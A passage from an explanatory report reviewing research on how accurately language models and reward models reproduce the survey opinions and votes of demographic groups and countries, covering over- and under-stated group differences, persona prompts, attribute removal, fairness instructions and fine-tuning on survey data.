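The model's default answers could be far from everyone's, including Americans'. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%. The actual share of people who chose the economy was 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

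When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers moved towards that country's but could overshoot. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered as a Russian, so its error went from about −30 percentage points to about +43.

Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people in the corresponding countries. One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. The model answered yes when asked in English how a Turkish person would respond, but no when asked in Turkish. In the survey, 57% of people in Turkey said yes.

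A later study had more success with language. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models with people in 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked the models what percentage of people would choose each option, instead of relying on the probabilities of single letters, and used the same score as OpinionQA.

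GPT-5, the newest model the researchers tested, had the highest average score, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It was not especially close to China, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's, so where a company is based is evidently a poor guide to whose opinions its model expresses.

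Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that countries with evenly split answers also scored higher on the GlobalOpinionQA surveys, so the same objection applies here. Liu and colleagues showed that shuffling the options hardly changed which countries scored well, with correlations between 0.966 and 0.997. This addresses the concern about option order but not the one about even splits, because evenly split answers look the same in any order.

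A better control is the comparison with the average answers of people in all the countries. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had high scores from DeepSeek-R1, but the worldwide average matched them even better, so their scores don't show that the model favours them. The United States scored about as high with the model as with the average. Some other developed countries scored higher with the model than with the average, and most countries, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, scored lower. An even split would not obviously produce this pattern. The evidence for a tilt towards richer countries therefore looks stronger than the evidence that any one country is well represented, although nobody has tested the even-split explanation directly on models that state percentages.

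Changing the language of the prompt raised the scores in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across eight languages and ten countries. The table shows the results for China from two of the models.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.835 | 0.817 |
| Chinese, no country named | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| English, answering as a person from China | 0.895 | 0.863 |
| Chinese, answering as a person from China | 0.898 | 0.883 |

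Naming the country helped more than switching the language, and for GPT-5 the language made almost no difference once the prompt named the country. Better models may explain the contrast with the 2023 results, but the method also changed, because Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions while Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations. Neither result shows that a model can predict differences among people within China.

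### Whose opinions reward models favour

Developers who train on human feedback usually do not have people rate every reply. They train a second system, a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two replies, the usual assumption is that people prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

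A reward score is thus already a kind of imputed utility, but for people in general and not for anyone in particular.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) examines whose opinions these scores favour. Seven publicly available reward models scored each possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, and the study converted the scores into percentages with the formula above, extended to more than two options. The models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but their rankings of the best-matched groups were largely similar, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 across all groups and 0.91 across income groups. The models best matched Southerners with little formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

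The even-split objection may explain this ranking, which would otherwise be surprising if reward models pushed chatbots towards the views of richer and more liberal people. The davinci base model had also scored highest for Southerners, people who did not finish high school and people with incomes under $30,000. The formula also turns similar scores into nearly even percentages; for example, scores of 1.0 and 1.2 become 45% and 55%. A reward model that barely distinguished between the answers would therefore look closest to whichever groups were most divided. Yang does not test this explanation in the main analysis, so the ranking is weak evidence that reward models favour poorer Southerners.

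There is better evidence that the choice of base model matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and found consistent differences in the values they rewarded. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. A developer with perfectly representative raters might therefore still get a skewed reward model.

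Describing a group to a reward model did not help much either. Yang tried three ways of putting a demographic description before each question, and the match with the group's real answers barely changed. For most groups, the match was better without the description. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond more to descriptions. But anyone who used scores from models like these as imputed utilities would assign nearly the same preferences to every group, however the prompt described it.

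## Which groups models predict badly when told who a person is

Even when told who a person is, models predict some groups less accurately than others. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared surveys answered by digital twins with real polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly overall and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Qi and colleagues simulated elections with persona prompts, and the vote shares for some racial and ethnic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more.

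The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites a reproduction of three questionnaires from Pew's standing panel. Before the results were broken down by group, the share of people choosing an answer was off by about 12 points on average across nearly 300 questions, which is enough to make a 60% majority look like a minority.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) is the widest survey of groups so far. It used persona prompts to have three leading models answer for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Across all these topics, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and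 for racial and ethnic minorities.

The problem remains even when models have more information about each person. Peng and colleagues gave each twin more than 500 of a person's answers and found five distortions, including "representation bias" (some groups being better represented than others) and ideological bias. They registered their overall accuracy measures in advance but looked for these distortions afterwards, so the list is more tentative than their main results.

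### Republicans and vaccine safety

Predictions of vaccine attitudes show one form that a larger error for one party can take. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, family income, religion and party of each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. The models predicted how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale. Each model answered ten times per person, and Huang and Lee kept the most common answer.

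In the table, an error of 1 means the imputed answer was one option away from the real one. The last column gives the signed error for all 340 people together, where a plus sign means the imputed answers showed too much agreement.

| Model | Average error, Democrats | Average error, Republicans | Signed error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | +0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | −0.56 |
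| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | +0.05 |

Every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, but the models made different errors. Of the real respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree.

Huang and Lee do not give signed errors for each party, but their direction is easy to guess. GPT-5.4-mini imputed no doubts about vaccines to anyone, so it must have missed the doubts of every Republican who had them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably made Republicans look much more hostile to vaccines than they are. In an imputed vote on a vaccination campaign, GPT-5.4-mini would leave out real Republican doubts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would add opposition that does not exist. Gemini 3 Flash was right on average, but its error for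 Republicans was still large, at 1.23.

Some of this difference may come from disagreement within groups rather than a flaw in the model, because a divided group is harder for anyone to predict. If 90% of a group give the same answer, one guess can be right for 90% of them, but if the group splits evenly between two answers, it can be right for only half. Republicans may be more divided about vaccines than Democrats are.

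That innocent explanation cannot easily account for Claude's errors, though. Guessing "agree" for everybody would be at most one option off for the 96% of respondents who did not disagree. Claude's average error of 1.62 is larger than that guess would produce, unless a very large share of the Republicans were among the few who disagreed. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap between the parties is much smaller, and the same explanation might account for most of it.

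Traits overlap, so a difference between parties could be a difference in, say, education. Huang and Lee therefore estimated how the size of the error changed with each trait while holding the other five constant. On vaccine safety, party was the only trait associated with larger errors in all three models. The expected error was larger for strong Republicans than for strong Democrats, by about 0.3 options for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.7 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four more years of education was associated with an error about 0.2 options smaller for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fits Ratto's result. Income made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit Ratto's result, but 340 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

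The group with the largest errors changed on a second question about COVID-19 vaccines, put to the same people. The models predicted how much confidence each person had in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety, with three possible answers. Differences between groups were smaller than on the first question, and people aged 56 and over had the largest errors in all three models. All three also placed too few people in the most confident category. In reality 43% had a great deal of confidence, but the imputed shares were 5%, 14% and 28%.

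### Guessing the average often works better

Ratto found that the models' answers for groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. Da Silva and colleagues similarly found that their models rarely beat the same kind of guess.

A model can do worse by using information about a group than by ignoring it. If 52% of women and 48% of men support a policy, guessing 50% for both is off by 2 points for each group. A model that correctly predicts higher support among women, but estimates 60% for women and 40% for men, is off by 8 points for each. Most differences between demographic groups are small, so a model can lose more accuracy by overstating them than it could gain by recognising them.

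The same thing happens with predictions about individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models (two versions of Claude and two of Llama) on ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey. They compared each model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits, and with standard statistical models trained on the real answers. On the General Social Survey, the language models at best tied with the lookup table, and the trained statistical models beat them. On the World Values Survey, the language models got 11 to 22 percentage points fewer answers right than the lookup table.

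Counting only exact matches might be too strict, since a prediction of "agree" is marked wrong when the person said "strongly agree". Chen and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses, and the models still did worse. Huang and Lee also found that a conventional statistical model using the same six traits had smaller average errors in five of six comparisons, with no clear difference in the sixth.

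These comparisons are not entirely fair to language models. Lookup tables and survey averages require real answers to the question at hand, whereas a language model can produce an answer when nobody has been asked. In these results, language models add little where survey data exist. Without survey data, there is no average to use instead, and no way to tell how far off the model is.

Using the average would not protect the groups that models misrepresent either, because the group furthest from it would have the largest error. In a population that is 90% White, that group will rarely be White people. The comparison does show that relying on a model's apparent knowledge of a group can give worse predictions than using the average.

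### Where models exaggerate differences and where they erase them

Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that Pew's digital twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Bang and colleagues found both patterns when they used persona prompts.

Chen and colleagues measured how much models overrate the importance of demographic traits. For each question, they calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. Political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

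A simplified case gives a feel for these numbers. With two equally large groups, a yes-or-no question and half the population saying yes, the share of variation explained is the square of the gap between the groups:

$$\text{share explained}=(p_A-p_B)^2.$$

A share of 1.5% then corresponds to a gap of about 12 points, such as 56% against 44%, and a share of 67% to a gap of about 82 points, such as 91% against 9%. The larger share would make conservatives and liberals seem deeply divided on a matter where they differ only slightly.

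But group membership can explain a high share of the variation in a model's answers even when the gap between groups is accurate. On a question with more than two answers, a model could get both groups' averages right while giving everyone within a group the same answer. Group membership would then explain 100% of the variation, only because the model had removed the differences within each group. The gaps themselves are therefore a better guide to what would happen in a vote. Chen and colleagues found that the models inflated these gaps two to four times.

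They also tested how using the imputed answers would affect decisions about which group to aim a product or programme at. A company or agency relying on those answers would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and in up to 72% of the cross-cultural ones. In up to 41% of the cross-cultural cases, the models produced a division between groups that did not exist among real people. Chance may have inflated the cross-cultural figures, because the models answered for only about 90 people per question, drawn from 63 countries. Chance cannot account for the 67% figure for confidence in banks, because random variation in a sample of 100 people would explain only a few per cent of the answers.

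Chen and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested exaggerated the importance of demographic traits at least as much as a small Llama model (8 billion parameters), and often more. This matches what Bang and colleagues found for political parties.

The opposite error is also common. Morris and colleagues tested a system of digital twins that pulled every party towards an even split. Its answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by only 6.6 for the public as a whole, because the parties' errors partly cancelled out.

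Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found that models hardly responded to descriptions of people on some questions. To make a model consider more than one point of view, they had it write several claims bearing on the question for each of a person's traits, summarise where the claims conflicted, and then answer as that person. On half of the 16 questions, all the claims took the same side, whatever the traits. For example, whichever group they were given, the models argued that a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public.

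Ratto's results suggest that whether the models compressed or exaggerated differences between groups depended largely on the question's topic. On some questions they erased differences in people's reports of their access to services and other parts of daily life, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

One possible reason is that people write much more about how groups differ in their politics and values than about how long a low-paid worker waits to see a doctor. A model would then have stereotypes to exaggerate about politics and values, but little information about access to care. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the pattern is worrying for anyone using a model to divide a health budget. Such a budget is supposed to respond to unequal access to services, and a model that erases this inequality would attribute the needs of well-served people to everybody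 else.

### Uncommon combinations of traits

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models' predictions with answers to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans' policy views. The models did substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Some people hope that models will be most useful for such groups, because pollsters struggle to reach them.

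On every issue the study examined, the models relied heavily on a person's party, and there was much less evidence that they accurately used anything else. This probably explains the errors. If a model treats "Republican" as the only informative word in a description, it predicts that a Black Republican will answer like a typical Republican, who is White.

Suppose 30% of White Republicans and 55% of Black Republicans support a policy, and Black Republicans make up 4% of the party. Overall support among Republicans is then 31%. A model that predicts 30% support in both groups is off by 1 point for the party but by 25 points for its Black members. Evaluating the model by party would show almost no error. Evaluating it by race might also show almost none, because most Black Americans are not Republicans and the model could be right about them.

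Relying on party is reasonable on average, because party predicts opinions on many policies better than age or race does. It fails for people whose other traits suggest different opinions than their party does. Imputation could help most with these people, because an ordinary survey of 1,000 Americans includes very few of them. But that also means the survey has too few of them to show the model's error.

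### Countries

Models were worse at predicting values around the world than American attitudes. Chen and colleagues found the shortfall of 11 to 22 points on the World Values Survey, where each description gave the person's country, age group, sex, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. On the American survey, the models sometimes tied with the lookup table.

Part of the difference may come from the baseline. Countries differ a great deal in religion and morals, so a table of real answers by country is a strong baseline, perhaps stronger than a table of Americans' answers by race and education. But a model needs the same information to represent people in those countries, and one that knew how Egyptians and Swedes usually answer would not trail the table by so much. Liu and colleagues showed that naming a country moves a model's overall answers closer to that country's,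 but this is evidently a long way from predicting what one resident will say.

In one example from the study by Yu and colleagues, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education had agreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. One model, answering as him, strongly disagreed, on the grounds that he would value education equally for both "despite past societal norms favoring boys".

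Across gender, politics and religion, the models matched people's exact answers only about 30% to 40% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Yu and colleagues blame training on human feedback, which teaches models widely accepted moral values and may leave them unable to represent people who reject those values. This is a plausible guess, since they did not compare models with and without such training. They also tested only 100 people. If they are right, models would undercount traditional views in the countries and groups where those views are common.

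A company may have good reasons for not wanting its chatbot to argue that girls need less education, but a model that imputes votes is supposed to predict what people want, even when its developers dislike those preferences. If some preferences should not count, an organiser can exclude them openly, rather than have the model replace them with more agreeable ones without anyone being told.

### Whether the same groups always lose

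The evidence so far seems to support two conflicting conclusions. Pew's results and Ratto's averages suggest that errors are concentrated in particular groups: Republicans, Black adults, and people with little money or education. If so, an organiser could look up which groups models predict badly and correct for the errors.

Other results suggest that no list of badly predicted groups would be reliable. Morris and colleagues found the largest errors for Democrats. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini was least accurate for independents, while the other two models were least accurate for Republicans. Ratto found that models differ in how they distort groups, and sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question.

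Da Silva and colleagues describe earlier work in which a group's error depended mainly on its distance from the model's average answer. That could reconcile many of these findings, because models differ in their default answers. Suppose that support for a policy is 30% in one group, 50% in a second and 80% in a third, and that two models ignore descriptions of people and always give their defaults, 45% for one model and 70% for the other. The model with the 45% default would have its largest error on the third group, while the other model would have its largest error on the first.

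| Group's real support | Signed error, default of 45% | Signed error, default of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +15 | +40 |
| 50% | −5 | +20 |
| 80% | −35 | −10 |

The first model's error is largest for the group with the most support, and the second model's is largest for the group with the least. These errors come from each model's default answer to the question rather than from a bias against either group. A different question would have different defaults, and a different group might be predicted worst.

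There could still be a pattern across many questions. If models' defaults are usually somewhat closer to the opinions of educated people or Democrats, less educated people and Republicans will be furthest from the default more often than others. They would then have the largest errors on average, as Ratto and Pew found, though not on every question. The two sets of findings would be compatible, because one is about averages over hundreds of questions and the other is about a particular model on a particular question.

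This explanation fits models that compress differences between groups. It doesn't explain models that exaggerate them, because a model that never departed from its default could not inflate gaps by a factor of two to four. When a model exaggerates, the error depends on how strong its stereotype of a group is, and the groups with the most distinctive public image, such as the two parties, are at greatest risk.

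For someone who has to make one decision with one model, the average over hundreds of questions only suggests which groups to check first. It doesn't give the size or even the direction of the error on that decision, as the vaccine question showed for Republicans, so a standard correction could make the error worse. Errors in opposite directions on different questions also don't make up for each other, because a group is harmed both when it gets a road it opposes and when it loses a clinic it wanted the next year.

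### Predicting effects is a different task

Language models have a better record with survey experiments, in which researchers typically show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Huang and Lee cite research in which simulations of nationally representative samples predicted the results about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of thousands of ordinary people. That record is sometimes a reason for optimism about imputation, but it concerns how much people's opinions change, and a vote depends on what those opinions are.

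Suppose 60% of older residents support a new bus route, and 65% support it after reading a leaflet about lower fares. A model predicts 40% support without the leaflet and 45% with it. The model correctly estimates the leaflet's effect at 5 percentage points, but in both cases it wrongly predicts that the route lacks majority support.

The signed error cancels out of the predicted effect because it is the same in both conditions, just as an equal error in two groups does not change the gap between them. A model could therefore predict effects equally well for every group while misstating one group's opinions by 20 points and another's not at all. Equal accuracy on experiments would not be evidence that imputed votes are equally accurate for those groups.

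The errors will not always cancel. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that 100% of people would agree that vaccines are safe, so no leaflet could have raised that figure, although 30% of the real respondents did not agree. Results on how well models predict experimental effects are also mixed. Peng and colleagues point to earlier research in which models overestimated the size of these effects, and to a test in which digital twins reproduced only about half of the effects seen in people.

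Overestimating effects matters less when the aim is to choose between messages, because the model may still rank them correctly. A council could reasonably use a model to pick the leaflet most likely to persuade its older residents, even if the same model is unfit to vote on their behalf.

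## How the information given to the model changes group errors

A group's error does not show what caused it. If a model makes men look too Republican, it may be putting too much weight on the word "man", or the error may come from something else in men's profiles, such as their ideology. To tell these apart, a researcher can keep the people and the question the same and compare the group's error when the model gets one attribute alone, the full profile, and the full profile without that attribute. If the error shrinks when the attribute is removed, the model was giving it too much weight, and if the error grows, the attribute carried information that the rest of the profile lacked.

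### Errors by gender and education

Qi and colleagues applied this test to their simulated elections, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They first measured the errors with full profiles. Claude got 82% to 85% of individual votes right, depending on the election, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was never more than 3.1 points off. The table shows the signed errors, in percentage points, in the Democratic share for the two groups with the most consistent errors.

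| Group and model | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men, Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| High school or less, Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| High school or less, Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Every entry is negative, so both models made these voters look more Republican than they were. Part of Llama's error in 2012 and 2016 comes from a shift towards the Republican candidate across the whole electorate (8.3 points in 2012). Claude had no such shift. It overstated the Democratic share among women by 3.3 to 8.6 points and understated it among men, which made the gender gap about three times its real size. Llama's gap was 2.3 to 3 times the real one.

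Errors by race were less stable. In 2020 both models put the Democratic share of Native American voters almost 14 points too high, but the sample included only 89 of these voters. Both models were within a point for Black voters. In 2016 Claude had no statistically significant error for any racial group. However, Hispanic men and Hispanic voters with at most a high school education repeatedly came out 15 to 22 points too Republican across elections and models, though small samples probably inflate these figures.

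### Removing gender, education or race

When the prompt gave only a voter's gender, Claude returned the same answer for that gender all 20 times, so the imputed gap between women and men was 100 points. The real gap in the 2020 sample was about 5.5 points. With the full profile, the imputed gap fell to about 20 points, and with gender removed from the profile, it fell to about 7.

When the profile left out gender, the model still produced a gender gap of roughly the right size, because women and men differ in other things the profile contained, such as ideology. Adding the word "woman" or "man" made the model count the difference twice.

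Race showed the opposite pattern. With the full profile, Claude's differences between racial groups were only 1.1 times the real ones, and Llama's matched them exactly. Without race, the other attributes could not make up for it, and the Democratic share Claude predicted for Black voters went from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low.

The next table shows the 2020 errors, in percentage points, after Qi and colleagues removed each attribute. The errors cover the groups that the removed attribute defines.

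| Model | Attribute removed | Worst-group error, before → after | Mean group error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
| Claude | Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
| Claude | Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |
| Llama | Gender | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Llama | Education | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Llama | Race | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Individual accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases, so it revealed none of this.

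The worst-group error can also mislead here. Without information about race, Claude's worst-group error rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance. But the worst group changed from a small number of Native American voters to a much larger number of Black voters. Llama's worst-group error fell slightly, even though its average error across racial groups rose by about 40%.

The overall error can shrink while one group's error grows. Removing gender from the information given to Claude sharply cut its error for men, but its error for women grew from about 3.5 points to at least 4.5. These figures can be worked out from the mean and worst errors because there are only two groups. The estimated gap between men and women was now nearly right because the estimates for both groups were off in the same direction.

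Two features of the experiment limit how far these results generalize. The profiles left out party identification, which predicts votes so well that including it might have hidden the effects of gender and education. Newspapers and pollsters also publish how large groups voted, so Claude's accuracy for Black voters may be partly recall of a published figure. The test shows that Claude needed the word "Black" to predict this group's votes accurately, but not whether it used the word to interpret a profile or to recall a figure.

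Removing sensitive attributes from the data helped with gender but did serious harm with race, so the results don't fully support the common instinct that removing them is fairer.

### Why asking five times does not help

Qi and colleagues also queried each model five times per voter and took the majority answer. Claude's accuracy in 2020 only rose from 84.7% to 84.8%, because it gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. If its mistakes had been independent from one run to the next, the majority answer would have been wrong for fewer than 3% of voters. Llama's runs agreed for 84% to 90% of voters, and its worst-group errors by race did not change significantly either.

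Majority voting across runs can create an error. Qi and colleagues give the example of a group in which 60% vote Democratic, and a model that gives each member a Democratic vote in three out of five runs. Any one run gets the group's Democratic share about right. But the majority answer is Democratic for every member, so the imputed share becomes 100%, an error of 40 percentage points.

Averaging the runs instead of taking the majority avoids this. If $\hat\theta_k$ is the group's imputed share in run $k$ and $\theta$ is the real share, then

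$$\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\theta_k-\theta\right|\le\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\hat\theta_k-\theta\right|,$$

so the average is never further off than a typical run. That guarantee is of little use when every run makes the same mistake. In the simulated elections, switching from majorities to averages changed the worst-group errors by 1.5 points at most, with no consistent direction.

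### Telling the model to be fair

Another simple remedy to try is adding an instruction to the prompt. Qi and colleagues told the models to consider individual factors such as ideology and to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. With this instruction, Claude's worst error for a racial group rose from 5.1 to 14.0 points in 2012 and from 12.4 to 25.8 points in 2020. In 2020 the group was again Native American voters, whom Claude had already portrayed as too Democratic.

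This is the expected result if the instruction made Claude put more weight on race, which it had been weighting about correctly. The imputed differences between racial groups in 2020 rose from 1.10 to 1.27 times the real ones. The wording also implies that members of a racial group share a preference, which encourages stereotyping.

A longer prompt, which kept the individual evidence and the racial community in separate blocks, harmed Claude's results less but did not reliably improve them. In 2012, it reduced Llama's worst error by gender from 12.7 to 5.4 points, but it did so by moving predictions for the whole electorate towards the Democrats, which offset Llama's Republican shift. In 2020, Llama had no such shift, and the prompt made no significant difference.

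Qi and colleagues also changed Llama's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They found a direction in those numbers that separated White voters from others and added it to the activations for every voter. This shifted the model's predictions for nearly everyone towards the Democratic candidate and almost doubled the worst error by gender.

All of these remedies targeted race, although the most consistent errors were about gender and education. The results are therefore good evidence that a vague appeal to fairness can backfire, but weaker evidence that no instruction could work. Nobody has tested an instruction that tells the model how large the real gender gap is.

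### Interviews and survey answers

Besides removing an attribute, another way to make a model rely less on stereotypes is to give it much more information about the person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey as that person. For comparison, it also answered from a short description of the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age.

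The original results were encouraging for groups as well as individuals. Using interviews instead of demographic descriptions reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups from 12.4 percentage points to 7.9. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 points to 2.1.

The researchers have since revised and retitled the paper, rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview. They also added simulations that used people's answers to other survey questions. The updated gaps between ideological groups are shown below.

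| What the model had | Gap between best- and worst-predicted ideological groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | 7.9 points |
| Interview | 6.9 points |
| Interview and survey answers | 5.2 points |
| Survey answers | 4.5 points |

The newer model started with a smaller gap, and interviews alone no longer reduced it by a statistically significant amount. Survey answers reduced it more. Gaps by education and income also shrank with richer information, while the gap by gender stayed close to zero. But the gap between racial groups, which interviews had narrowed in the first version, now grew when the model was given interviews, as did the gap by religious attendance.

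The interviews may have helped so little with ideology because they often didn't reveal participants' political views. Park and colleagues checked how often the transcripts from a sample of 200 participants stated or implied the answer to a survey question. They did so for 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but for only 26% of questions about political attitudes and votes. A conservative who supports gun permits may never mention it in two hours of conversation about family and work. Their answers to other political questions are more likely to reveal such a disagreement with their own side.

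These figures compare accuracy but don't show the direction of the errors. The sample also contained few of the people whom models tend to predict badly. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they collected the data before founding it.

Anyone who can interview a resident for two hours can also ask about the new bus route directly, so Park and colleagues recommend rich self-reports when the same simulation will answer many different questions.

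### When changing the whole identity barely matters

The simulated elections suggest that models react too strongly to demographic labels. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found almost the opposite in Mistral-7B, a small model. The prompts described a group by two traits, such as age and party, and used questions from Pew's opinion polls. Replacing the whole description with another group's brought the model's answers closer to that group's real answers by less than 2% of the model's total error. In one example, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 points, but the model's answers for them differed by 1.7 points.

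An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B reacted only slightly more, at 3.9%. The figure was highest, about 10%, when the description combined race with political ideology.

The way Robbani measured movement explains some of the conflict. Suppose that 40% of one group and 50% of another support a policy, and a model predicts 35% and 65%. Its prediction moves by 30 points when the description changes, three times the real gap. But both predictions are 15 points from the second group's true figure, so a measure of progress towards that figure would be zero. A small value can therefore come from a model that ignores the description or from one that overshoots. The example of the two age groups points to a model that ignores the description, but it is a single question.

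The task probably matters more. Few choices have stronger group stereotypes than a vote for president, while a poll question about privacy or family life may call up no stereotype at all. Consistent with this, ideology produced the largest movement in Mistral-7B, and every full profile in the simulated elections included it.

Other differences between the studies do not fully explain the contrast in their results. Model size cannot be the main reason, because Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Mistral-7B, yet it more than doubled the gender gap. Short prompts cannot be the main reason either, because Claude's most extreme answers came from prompts that gave a single attribute. Robbani measured the probabilities of the answer letters, while Qi and colleagues had the models name a candidate, which can turn a slight preference into a whole vote. But the gender gap was just as exaggerated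 when Qi and colleagues averaged Llama's votes over five runs, which preserves some of the model's uncertainty. Mistral-7B might still have distinguished between groups more in written answers, which Robbani did not test.

Robbani also found that Mistral-7B encoded information about groups that its answers did not reflect. The model's internal representations of groups with similar opinions tended to be closer together. A simple statistical model trained on one small part of the activations predicted groups' answers 21% to 31% more accurately than the language model's own replies, but the average of other groups' real answers to the same question was even more accurate. The link between similar opinions and similar representations was weakest for combinations of race and religion, so better access to what the model encodes would not help all groups equally.

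### Fine-tuning on survey data

If a model has some knowledge of groups but uses it badly, training on real answers might teach it to respond to descriptions properly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four models on 3,229 Pew questions, using the answers of 22 groups of Americans. For each group and question, the training reduced the quantity

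$$\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of the group that chose answer $a$ and $q(a)$ is the probability the model gave it. This penalty is large when many people chose an answer that the model considered unlikely, so a model that gives the whole group its most popular answer does badly.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on other questions, measuring the Wasserstein distance between imputed and real answers. They compared this with the distance between two samples of real people, which is about the best that any model could do. For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the gap to that limit in each of the 22 groups. The researchers think the gains were so similar across groups because each group had the same number of training examples.

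Results for groups absent from the training data improved almost as much, by 43% on average. These groups include all the age groups in the next table, where lower numbers are better.

| Group | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 |
| Aged 30–49 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 0.014 |
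| Aged 65 or over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| High school graduates | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.017 |
| Postgraduates | 0.174 | 0.106 | 0.015 |

The difference between the two parties nearly disappeared. The error for people over 65 also fell, but it was still the largest among these groups, at almost nine times the limit.

Fine-tuning also made the model more sensitive to the descriptions in its prompt. Before fine-tuning, changing the level of education named in the prompt made little difference to how well the answers matched each group. Afterwards, the model's answers for a given level were closest to the real answers of people at that level or a similar one, even though the training data had covered only two of the six levels. Robbani found that Mistral-7B lacked this sensitivity to identity.

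Robbani suspects that such training teaches a model the surface features of particular surveys without connecting them to the knowledge it already has, which would explain why the gains weaken on new surveys. However, the gains did not weaken much in Suh and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning reduced the error relative to the best alternative by 32% to 46% on unfamiliar Pew questions and by 39% to 42% on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

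More training data would reduce errors, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that lowering Mistral-7B's average error from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data as they had. They tested groups defined by a single trait and left combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, as an open question.

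## Evaluating errors group by group

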